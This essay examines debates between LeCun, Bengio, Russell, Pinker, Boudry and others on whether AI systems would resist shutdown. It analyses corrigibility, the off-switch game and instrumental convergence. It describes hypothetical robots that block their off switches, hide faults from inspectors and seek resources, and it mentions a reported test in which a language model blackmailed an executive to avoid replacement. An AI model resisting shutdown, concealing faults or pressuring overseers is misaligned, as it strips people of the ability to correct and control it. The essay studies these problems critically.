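LeCun's position here differs greatly from the one in the Scientific American article. He no longer argues from survival instincts and testosterone, and he concedes that designers will make mistakes, but he expects them to notice the mistakes and be able to fix them. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* records him giving the same answer later. He says AI will become safe through repeated refinement, as cars and airplanes did, and that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

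Bengio wrote the last comment in the 2019 exchange. He argued that when only weak humans had badly aligned goals, the damage was limited and local. As agents become smarter and more powerful, they can more easily exploit the gap between what people asked for and what they meant, and each mistake does more damage, so there may be little warning and little time to react. Bengio's views have since moved further from LeCun's. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he describes LeCun as a friend with very different views on some of these issues.

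The coffee robot fits either forecast, depending on when the engineers find the barrier. If they see it going up, they add a penalty, and the next robot is safer. If they find it only when they reach for the switch, they can no longer turn this robot off, and LeCun's method of refinement works only if they have another way to stop it.

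## LeCun's later case that safe goals can be built in

LeCun gave no design for the machine he was discussing in his five replies to Russell in 2019, but he has since proposed one, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system predicts the results of its possible actions, scores them against an explicit objective, and carries out the plan with the best score. The objective covers both the task and guardrails, which are constraints or extra terms meant to rule out harmful behavior. If LeCun is right, the system cannot drop a guardrail to get its task done, because it can choose actions only by scoring plans against both.

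LeCun outlined this case before the Facebook exchange. His slides *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) described an agent whose objective is partly "hardwired and immutable" and partly trainable. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which he calls a position paper, filled in the details. Most of it is about making machines more capable, but a few passages on costs contain the core of his later case for safety.

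### A machine that plans against costs

In the 2022 design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an "actor" proposes a sequence of actions. A world model, which the machine has learned largely by observation, predicts what would follow. A cost module assigns a cost to the predicted states, and the actor revises its proposal until it finds a low-cost plan. It then carries out the first step and starts again. Engineers have long controlled machines in roughly this way, but with models and costs they wrote by hand.

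The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*).

*IC* is the intrinsic cost, which measures the machine's immediate "discomfort". Designers hard-wire it, and learning doesn't change it. *TC* is the trainable critic, which learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs, so the machine doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. Both are weighted sums of simpler terms, and another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task.

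Suppose a hospital robot can take a short route through a crowded corridor or a longer one around it. It gives the short route a penalty of 2 for time and 5 for a predicted collision, a total of 7. It gives the long route a penalty of 4 for time alone, so it goes around without anyone having programmed the detour. LeCun argues that writing an objective is simpler than writing out behavior, and more robust because the machine can adapt when conditions change. This partly answers the complaint by Leike and colleagues that listing constraints is laborious and brittle, because one term for collisions covers every corridor in which the world model can predict a collision.

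The intrinsic cost can also include rules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things this cost would measure. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), Anna Dawid and LeCun compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people, which resembles his 2019 comparison with education and laws. In slides from a July 2023 talk, LeCun (2023) separated the task objective from the guardrail objective. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he described such systems as safe by construction, with risks comparable to those of aviation.

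The 2022 design lets the configurator change the weights on the intrinsic costs, which makes "by construction" harder to justify. If it cut the weight on collisions from 1 to 0.3 for an urgent delivery, the short route would cost 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the robot would push through the crowd even though the hard-wired term had not changed. LeCun could fix this by preventing the configurator from changing the guardrail weights.

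LeCun's case is harder to make for the machine's fast mode. Planning is slow, so his design trains a reactive policy to copy the planner's choices, much as people stop thinking about a practiced skill. In this mode the machine picks an action without using the world model or the cost. A guardrail then works only as well as the policy has copied it, so the fast mode depends on training much as the systems LeCun wants to replace do.

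Fixing the intrinsic cost is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2019 view that people must update objectives whenever bad effects appear. In 2022 he wrote that neither learning nor "external modifications" should be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. The two views are compatible if the cost stays fixed while a machine runs and engineers revise it for the next version. Correcting a mistake would then mean taking the current machine out of service, so LeCun's method of refinement still needs a machine that lets people switch it off.

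### Hunger, pain and curiosity

The Scientific American article argued that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. Three years later, LeCun proposed building something close to one into AI. His examples of intrinsic costs for a robot include "pain" from overloads and dangerous temperatures, "hunger" when its energy runs low, and "instinctive fears". He adds curiosity, pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort at human pain.

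In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argued that several of these drives work against human control. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it thinks people might not recharge it. One that dislikes pain has a reason to get away from people who might cause it. A curious machine has a reason to seek control over its circumstances if people might give it nothing interesting to do. In these examples, the built-in drives are final goals, and seeking control is an instrumental goal that follows from them.

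The strength of these reasons depends on the numbers, as it did for the coffee robot. A robot that people reliably recharge stands to lose very little by leaving them in control. Byrnes shows that LeCun's drives would give a robot some reason to take control from people, but not that this reason would outweigh its reasons not to.

Byrnes has two objections to deleting the troublesome drives. The first is that a capable machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and LeCun seems to agree. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions*, he says future systems should be able to tell when their predictions are unreliable, try the action and correct their model, as infants do when they throw toys from a highchair. Byrnes's second objection is that the problem would remain without those drives, because a machine that wants to design a better solar cell also has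 reasons to gather resources and stay in operation.

LeCun's design also includes kinder drives to counter these, but Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write them. He considers one approach, in which engineers show people video from the robot's cameras, ask them to rate how much joy, pain or praise each frame contains, train a neural network on the ratings, and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. That network would give a high score to a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips who thank the machine for keeping the drug flowing. Byrnes does not claim that the machine would necessarily set out to create such a room, but he worries that the network has to judge situations far from anything in its training while the planner searches for whatever scores best, including situations the network wrongly scores highly. The critic raises the same problem, since it has to estimate the cost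 of plans unlike anything the machine has tried.

A reader objected that LeCun's cost module would probably take its input from the machine's internal representation of the world rather than from raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might reduce one of the problems, but noted that labeling would become harder because people would have to rate states they cannot easily interpret. He also asked how a frozen cost could still work when the representation it depends on keeps changing as the machine learns. The question applies to any version of LeCun's proposal, because a guardrail that correctly identifies "a human in danger" today may misclassify the same situation after the world model changes.

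Byrnes anticipates the objection that it is unfair to demand finished code from a position paper that leaves most of its parts unfinished. He compares the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that has only a few sentence fragments on whether the species will care about people. He thinks that question should come before the rest of the work. He grants that kind humans are decent evidence that a solution exists, but not proof, because human kindness may depend on growing up in a human body among other people.

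LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. His closest reply is a general statement in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* that making AI safe will not be easy, as making jetliners reliable was not, but that calling the problem unsolvable is premature and most likely false. Byrnes claimed only that the problem is unsolved, and he asked LeCun to work on it.

### Language models and implicit goals

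LeCun's proposal is also a criticism of the language models that now dominate AI. In a set of slides, LeCun (2024) calculates that if each token (roughly, each piece of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, that gives 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Models that write out their reasoning can catch and correct mistakes, so the formula greatly underestimates accuracy. But his point about control does not depend on the formula. Training can make a language model less likely to do something harmful, but a plain language model has no separate component that checks each action against a rule.

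In February 2026 LeCun disagreed on these grounds with Bengio, who had spoken at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces what LeCun wrote. By LeCun's account, Bengio wanted AI systems that make predictions without any goal, like an idealized scientist, because goals could give a machine dangerous drives. LeCun objected that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but for the opposite reason, because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He proposed instead a system that can only fulfill the goals people give it, within its guardrails.

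His objection only partly applies to Bengio's proposal. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes predictors that would understand the world but, like the laws of physics, would not prefer one outcome to another. A weather model, for example, has a training objective, accuracy, and is very useful, but it does not try to bring about rain. Bengio is partly responsible for the misunderstanding. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested that the plan was more compatible with agency than people had realized, Bengio agreed and said he could have communicated it better.

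Bengio also disputes the idea that language models lack goals. In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he explains that developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then train it by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, completed tasks and responses that people approve of. Afterwards the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming. Some of the resulting goals are implicit. A model rewarded for pleasing its raters, for instance, may learn to flatter or deceive them. Bengio applies the convergence argument directly to such systems, and adds that imitation may reinforce self-preservation because human writing contains so much of it.

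Bengio's argument is stronger here. LeCun's description fits the imitation stage of training, but LeCun himself explained to Manyika that developers also have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model so that its answers get higher ratings. His complaint would be stronger if he said that language models have objectives nobody can read. He and Bengio could then agree on much of the problem while disagreeing about the solution.

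In the post, LeCun departs from his 2019 position without saying so. If language models are dangerous because they copy people, then machines can pick up human motives from text, and his argument from evolution no longer shows that machines will lack them. He had also told Russell that trained systems carry out their task without regard to the objective used to train them. An objective-driven machine, however, checks every plan against its objective as it runs. It is therefore much closer to Russell's coffee robot than the systems of 2019 were, and LeCun has given up one of his best reasons for doubting that Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization.

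In return he gets a better safeguard. In 2019 he spoke of adding terms to the objective, but a penalty that was large enough for one coffee delivery was too small for 100. In 2026 he wrote that the system *must* abide by its guardrails. A strict constraint rules out any plan that violates it, however much coffee is at stake. It could also require an outcome instead of forbidding a particular route, for example that people must remain able to switch the robot off. That would rule out the button, the barrier and the forcefield together, as well as routes no designer had thought of, provided the world model could predict where they led.

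This is LeCun's case at its strongest, and the difficulty now lies in wording the constraint. A rule against damaging the switch would not stop a robot from hiding a fault from its owner or talking the owner out of using the switch. Almost every action also carries some tiny risk of damaging a switch, so the designers would have to say how much risk is acceptable and trust the machine's estimate of it. For current systems, LeCun instead blamed that year's incidents on leaky sandboxes when he spoke to Forlini (2026) for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

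### When a robot has a reason to defer

Russell's alternative to a guardrail is a machine that doesn't know exactly what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues modeled such a machine in the off-switch game, where a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human veto it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone, even without an added penalty for resistance, because a veto gives it useful information about whether the action is good.

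The gain of 4 disappears if the robot is already certain of the action's value. If that value is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so any loss from waiting makes acting the better choice. Under the original odds, acting is better if the delay loses more than 4.

Human error matters too. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose the human makes the wrong call with probability *e* in either case. Waiting is then worth 10(*p* − *e*), while acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting is better than acting only when

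*e* < 1 − *p*.

The robot prefers to defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than its own plan. At *p* = 0.6 it defers to a human who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at *p* = 0.99 it defers only to one who is wrong less than 1% of the time. This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a design mistake, the robot overrides people in just the cases where they are right to intervene.

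In this game, LeCun's machine has no incentive to let a person switch it off, because its intrinsic cost is fixed and fully specified, and it can learn nothing more about its goal from the person's decision. LeCun could define the cost in terms of what people want and have the machine learn what that is, but that would move his design toward Russell's proposal. Otherwise he needs a guardrail that deals explicitly with shutdown.

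### Boudry's zero-reward clause

In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry proposes telling an AI never to resist shutdown or reprogramming, and adding that "any such resistance will set your reward function to zero". He thinks it would obviously be foolish to build a machine that resists its own maker.

Suppose a robot has 100 deliveries left, each worth 1, when its owner orders it to shut down. If it complies, it makes no more deliveries and earns 0. If it resists and someone notices, the clause also gives it 0, so it has nothing to lose by resisting. If there is a 5% chance that nobody notices, resisting has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = 5.

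The clause works better before the order arrives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner will switch the robot off for good after inspecting it. If the robot does not interfere, it will make 90 deliveries on average. Blocking the switch would secure 100, but the robot gets nothing if this triggers the clause, so it leaves the switch alone. Now suppose the robot can hide the fault that the inspection would reveal, but doing so means making one fewer delivery. If the clause does not count concealment as resistance, the robot does best by hiding the fault, which prevents the order and is worth 99 deliveries.

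Boudry could repair the first weakness by making resistance worse than shutdown. If the robot received a penalty of 10 instead of zero when its resistance was noticed, resisting an order with a 5% chance of going unnoticed would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5, and the robot would comply. The same penalty would be too small for 1,000 deliveries. Concealment is harder to address, because the designers need a definition of resistance that covers everything a capable machine might do to prevent the order.

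The two better ideas in Boudry's essay are that an AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorized people, and that its goals should hold "only while you are running". Researchers have studied versions of both and found them harder to specify than they sound.

### The shutdown problem

Rewarding the robot for complying is the natural alternative to punishing it for resisting. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). If the robot expects a reward of 100 for running and less than 100 for shutting down, it still has a reason to prevent the shutdown order. If it expects more than 100 for shutting down, it has a reason to provoke the order, perhaps by alarming its owner. The same choice arises in LeCun's design. He counts pain as a positive cost and allows pleasure to count as a negative one, so whether his machine would rather be on or off depends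 on the cost its designers assign to being off.

Only an exact match removes both incentives, and the value of running changes all the time. Soares and colleagues therefore considered a method that Armstrong had proposed, which recalculates the payment so that it always matches. Let *N* be what the robot expects if nobody presses the button, *S* the value it places on shutting down properly, and *q* the probability that somebody presses. On shutdown, the robot receives *S* plus a correction of *N* − *S*. Its overall expectation is

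(1 − *q*) × *N* + *q* × (*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

The probability *q* no longer appears, so the robot gains nothing by making shutdown more or less likely, which is a mathematical version of Boudry's indifference.

But a robot that maximizes *N* plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It will not give up even 0.002 of its reward to repair a broken switch. If it builds a helper robot, it will leave out the off switch if doing so takes slightly fewer resources. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, passes the same behavior on to anything it builds, and otherwise does its job. They could not show that any proposal met all these requirements.

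The philosopher Elliott Thornley explained why the difficulty is so general in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do it. One condition is that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or values them exactly equally. If it values continuing to run and shutting down equally, a small improvement to either outcome, such as one extra coffee, breaks the tie and gives it a reason to interfere. Thornley also found that agents that care more about the distant future will give up more to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, yet these are the agents an owner would want for a long job.

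The theorems leave room for a solution that gives up at least one of their assumptions, and Thornley gives up the assumption that the agent can rank all outcomes. He proposes agents that have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, but no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. Having no preference differs from valuing two outcomes equally, because a small improvement to one does not make the agent prefer it. For example, someone torn between two careers usually remains torn if one pays ten dollars a year more.

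In the coffee robot example, building the barrier lowered the robot's score by 0.002 but raised its chance of making the delivery from 99% to 100%, so an ordinary maximizer built it. Thornley's robot compares its options separately for each length of run. If it runs long enough to deliver the coffee, it scores 1 without the barrier and 0.998 with it. If it is shut down before the delivery, it scores 0 without the barrier and −0.002 with it. The barrier lowers the score in both cases, and its only benefit is to make the longer run more likely, which the robot gives no weight to. So it doesn't build the barrier, whether the chance of shutdown is 1% or 99%. This gives a precise meaning to Boudry's phrase "only while you are running".

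The proposal has gaps of its own. If the quickest path to the coffee machine runs over the off switch's cable, the robot has no reason to go around it. The proposal also doesn't improve the robot's other goals. It is meant to preserve people's ability to stop a machine, but a machine with bad goals could still do damage before anyone decides to stop it.

Training a system to have such preferences is a separate task. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in gridworlds where they collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The agents played each world repeatedly. The reward depended on how much an agent collected compared with the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and it shrank each time the agent repeated a run length. An agent did best under these rules by choosing between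 long and short runs at random and collecting as much as possible in either, and the agents learned to do both.

This is encouraging evidence that people can train the behavior at all, but choosing at random in a small grid still falls short of accepting shutdown in the real world. Thornley has to argue that an agent that chooses at random has no preference between the lengths, and so wouldn't give anything up to change its chances of shutdown when the outcome is uncertain. A more capable system might also learn to randomize in situations that resemble its training and behave differently elsewhere.

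LeCun could not add Thornley's idea to his 2022 design as another guardrail term. The planner ranks every plan by its total predicted cost across all steps, so it compares plans that end in an early shutdown with plans that do not. Thornley wants a machine that never makes this comparison, and another term would only change the result.

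## Pinker and Boudry on evolution and the will to power

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the argument from evolution before LeCun and Zador published theirs. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him complaining that predictions of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He repeated the charge in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and returned to AI risk in exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the commentator Richard Hanania and Russell. Boudry agrees with him about evolution but also directly challenges instrumental convergence, which Pinker has addressed only in passing.

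### Being smart and wanting something

Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt adapted from the book, begins with the common analogy that a machine cleverer than humans would domesticate or exterminate us, as we have done to many less clever animals. Pinker replies that this confuses thinking with wanting. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal must come from elsewhere. He argues that human reasoning is accompanied by a desire to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced our species. A designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

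Pinker knows that this is the orthogonality thesis. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, he called the term a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. Russell does use the analogy Pinker attacks, writing of a "gorilla problem" because the survival of gorillas now depends on human goodwill. But people can clear a forest for farmland without wishing to dominate gorillas, and Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker in the field who worried about a will to dominance.

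Orthogonality is also less comforting than Pinker suggests, because it makes his case for safety, like Zador's and LeCun's, depend on the machine's goals.

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Pinker adds that we already have an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer, namely women. Boudry likes the line, but he concedes in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. Those are the first two items on Bostrom's list of convergent means, so the example doesn't answer Bostrom, though it is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence to bring conquest.

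### "Artificially stupid"

Pinker's other main argument is about hypothetical accidents, such as a machine told to make paperclips turning people into paperclips, or one told to control the water level behind a dam flooding a town. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system pursuing one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid". In *Enlightenment Now*, he calls these stories self-refuting because they require engineers who can design an omnipotent machine but give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands what people meant. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an add-on to intelligence but "is intelligence", as is interpreting a speaker's intentions.

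Pinker's claim that a machine with badly chosen goals isn't intelligent is hard to reconcile with his argument about evolution, which treats goals as separate from intelligence. His definition of intelligence supports that separation. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and gives the example of a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win and stupid for a team trying to lose. By this definition, turning people into paperclips may be an intelligent strategy for a machine whose goal is to get paperclips, even though it is a stupid way to serve people.

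Pinker adds that "attain a goal" is shorthand for attaining several goals that trade off against one another. But a machine can only balance the goals it has. Suppose the controller of his dam has goals for the water level, electricity and wear on the gates. Opening the gates fully scores 10 for the water level but loses 2 for electricity and 1 for wear, for a total of 7. Opening them halfway scores 5 − 1 = 4. The controller weighs its three conflicting goals correctly, opens the gates fully and floods the town. Adding a fourth goal that subtracts 1,000 for a flooded town would reverse the decision without making the controller any better at weighing goals.

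Russell gave essentially this reply on the podcast. He said the number of goals a machine has is "a complete red herring", because they all add up to a single ranking of possible futures. The important question is whether that ranking leaves out something people care about. Lists of human values don't mention the color of the sky, because nobody has proposed making it orange with pink stripes, but many people would be very upset if a machine did. Russell added that an optimizer will typically push whatever its goals leave out to extremes, because this lets it do better on the goals it has.

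Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal. When Russell repeated the point, Pinker again said it would be absurd to build an all-powerful machine and tell it only to maximize human happiness. He didn't explain why a longer list of goals would be complete.

Pinker's point about intentions has a similar weakness. A machine that knows "grab the waiter" is not an order to lift a man over its head has a correct belief about what the speaker wants. But Pinker insists elsewhere that beliefs are not desires, so that belief doesn't by itself make the machine want the same thing. His point is a good answer to the fear that a brilliant machine will misunderstand its instructions, but the best-defended version of the argument concerns a machine that understands them and pursues something else.

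### What engineers would build

The two arguments fit together if "stupid" describes the whole project rather than the machine's skill at planning. Because intelligence doesn't supply goals, engineers have to supply them. Competent engineers would include many goals, test the result, and never put a single-minded optimizer in charge of anything important. Pinker often seems to mean this. He told Russell that a super-optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, which would make little sense if the machine were too stupid to do harm. He also says in the ArtsJournal passage that no technologically sophisticated society would "invent and empower" such a system.

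On this reading, Pinker accepts orthogonality and expects alignment to be manageable, much as LeCun did when he talked about cars without brakes. Pinker told Russell that car designers aim for more than speed and also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

Pinker gives better evidence in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transportation accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and new designs. He complains that people who predict disaster write as though none of this had happened and engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

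That record is a serious reason for optimism and probably the best part of Pinker's case, but it is a record of learning from deaths. The catalytic converter is an awkward example for him because carmakers sold cars for decades without one, while exhaust polluted the air of large cities. The original objective left out clean air, and people added it later. They could do so because the first mistakes were survivable and because cars, unlike the agents in the convergence argument, did nothing to prevent a redesign.

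Russell doubted that testing would be enough. He pointed out that Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug, and that a test of a powerful agent would have to cover all the ways it could use the world to reach its objective. Yet he also said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict development or work out how to make the machines safe. He and Pinker disagreed less about whether AI would destroy humanity than about how to prevent that. Russell thought engineers make things safe by describing how they could fail, while Pinker thought scenarios such as floods and forced cancer experiments were too far-fetched to count as engineering.

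### Survival as a means

A reader of Hanania's newsletter complained that Pinker asks why an AI would want to kill everyone and has for years ignored the standard reply that a machine's goals may happen to be incompatible with human survival. The complaint is unfair, because Pinker discussed the paperclip maker at length in 2018, even if his answer was inadequate. He has also addressed the idea that an AI might seek survival only as a means to its other goals.

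On the 2020 podcast, Pinker raised the subject himself, before Russell had replied to any of his arguments about existential risk. He described an argument that a system with goal X must maximize its own survival "at all costs", because it can't achieve X if it doesn't exist. He called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting it run out of power, and nobody would buy one that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down. A bee dies when it stings, because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony, not itself. He concluded that an intelligent system does not, by definition, have to maximize its own power or survivability.

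He is right about that, but Bostrom claims only that many agents would have some reason to survive. The iPhone makes no plans that a dead battery could interrupt, so it isn't a counterexample.

The bee illustrates the thesis. Suppose the bee's final goal is the colony's safety, and that stinging an intruder is worth 5 units of safety while the rest of the bee's working life is worth 2. The bee then serves its goal better by stinging an intruder and dying, but if there is no intruder, it does better by staying alive. Survival is therefore an instrumental goal for the bee. A coffee robot with this kind of goal structure would sacrifice itself if that got the coffee delivered, and it would have a reason to resist an owner who tried to switch it off before the coffee arrived.

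In his reply, Russell put the rest of the argument to Pinker without returning to survival. Citing Omohundro, he said that a super-optimizer with any finite list of goals would try to acquire computing power and any other resources that would help it achieve them. He said designers could add prohibitions, but the structure of the argument would stay the same. Pinker had interrupted to say he had some responses. When his turn came, he talked about the common sense of engineers and the implausibility of the examples, but he never answered the point about resources.

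In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker again warned against the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". By then he had heard the instrumental argument and rejected an exaggerated version of it, but here he went back to arguing against a built-in drive to dominate, a claim that is much easier to refute.

### How much power a machine could gain

Pinker also doubts that a "superintelligence" could exist. He regards intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular goals and environments, and he expects AI to bring "better and better gadgets" but never an all-purpose genius. If he is right, machines might still have reasons to seek power, but they would be much less likely to gain enough to disempower humanity.

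Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine a computer simulation of Einstein's brain that thought a thousand times faster, then many such simulations of other geniuses working together. Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If every extra step in a theory multiplies the number of candidates by ten, a thousandfold speedup gets a blind search only three steps further. Aaronson objected that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for skipping bad candidates as well as the extra speed, and his is the stronger argument. Pinker makes a better point when he says that experiments take time, so faster scientists wouldn't speed up science in proportion. This would slow a machine's rise to power, but it might not limit how much power the machine eventually gained.

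The debate continued in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). The blogger Sarah Constantin had asked why Pinker defends the idea of general intelligence in human psychology but won't extend it to machines. Pinker answered that psychologists' measure of general intelligence only summarizes differences among people, much as an overall rating summarizes differences among cars. He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", a word everyone understands even though it corresponds to nothing in physiology. Aaronson replied that people from a few centuries ago would regard a video call as a superpower. He also asked whether a tool that did everything important better than people would be just a tool.

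The picture of AI as separate gadgets has become less accurate. In the first exchange, Pinker observed that nobody used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show off what it could do. People now use its successors for all three tasks, and a single model can do them all.

Pinker's exchange with Hanania grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Pinker complains about long chains of abstract reasoning, with "one dubious assumption after another", that compound our ignorance at every step. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 11%. This is a fair warning about the full risk argument, although an 11% chance of losing control to machines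 would still be alarming. It is a weaker objection to instrumental convergence, which needs only a few assumptions.

Pinker told Russell that people multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses to justify worrying about anything, even "toxic killer gerbils". Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding such gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether it was a good idea.

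### Boudry's chess engine

Boudry gives a much better account of the convergence argument. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), which Human Progress also published, he explains that survival and resources may still be useful to a machine with a boring goal, such as forecasting the weather. He acknowledges that the argument requires "no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all". He objects that it assumes goals that persist over time and hold across contexts. He argues that human goals are like that because evolution made them so, and that there is no reason to expect the same of AI.

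His main example is a chess engine. It chooses moves that maximize its chance of winning, but its goal is confined to one game, or even one move. No engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though, as he puts it, "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". He says language models are equally indifferent to interruption, and he dismisses as role-play the tests in which one blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced.

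Boudry is right to question the step from usefulness to pursuit. He grants that survival would be useful for many goals but denies that AI systems would therefore pursue it, so he accepts what Thorstad calls Goal Realization and rejects Goal Pursuit. But the chess engine can't support this conclusion. It models only the board and pieces and can only make legal moves, so it can't represent being unplugged or act to prevent it. It would behave the same way if its goal were to win every game for the next thousand years, so we can't infer from its behavior whether short-lived goals make a machine safe. Omohundro's chess robot is different because its model of the world includes the plug and it can act to protect it.

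The gridworld agents that Leike and colleagues trained are a better test, because they could disable their own interruption. Their goal was about as narrow as the engine's, since it covered a single short episode, yet one of the two learning algorithms still learned to press the button that disabled interruption. The goal had to extend past the moment of interruption, but it didn't have to persist over the long term or stay consistent across contexts.

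The engine does show that a system can be superhuman at a task without any access to its own off switch. This is a useful form of safety, but it becomes harder to keep as tasks get broader. As Russell explained on the podcast, a Go program sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses among a few hundred moves, whereas an agent in the real world has to infer what it can't see, learn the rules as it goes and sometimes plan years ahead. AI researchers make progress by removing such restrictions. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, has to understand shutdowns because shutting down machines is part of its job.

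Boudry himself has accepted most of this. In the paper *The Selfish Machine?*, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich say that a chess program lacks "situational awareness", meaning any conception of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. They add that developers will probably have strong incentives to build systems with such awareness, and that these systems would be agents in a sense much closer to the human one.

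In the later essay Boudry allows that future systems may have more complex aims, but says the goals people give them should always be conditional and limited in time. This is sensible advice, but designers may not follow it, and a trained system may not end up with the time limit they intended.

### Dogs, house cats and natural selection

Pinker's and LeCun's argument from evolution depends on the assumption that AI systems don't evolve. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, disputes this using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variations affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the variations. Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet them, since there are many different systems and companies keep and copy the features of successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism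 evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who can return a favor. He doesn't expect those circumstances to hold between humans and far more capable machines, so he predicts that the most selfish AI systems will outcompete the others.

Boudry and Friederich accept that the three conditions hold but reject Hendrycks's prediction. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Hendrycks's definition of natural selection is broad enough to include breeding, but his prediction depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is much closer to domestication. Engineers, rather than competition among models in the wild, turn a model like GPT-4 into a successor like GPT-5. They have some idea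 of what a change will do, redesign systems in large leaps, and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas animals inherit small variations from their parents.

Their test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are doubtful cases because most choose their own mates. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

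This is a good answer to Hendrycks because it shows where his argument changes the meaning of a key term. But Boudry and Friederich quote a passage from Darwin that points to a weakness in their answer, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a developer who selects AI systems by their behavior in tests can't distinguish one that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Boudry's essay lists obsequiousness among the traits that developers have selected for, as one would expect if people reward whatever pleases them.

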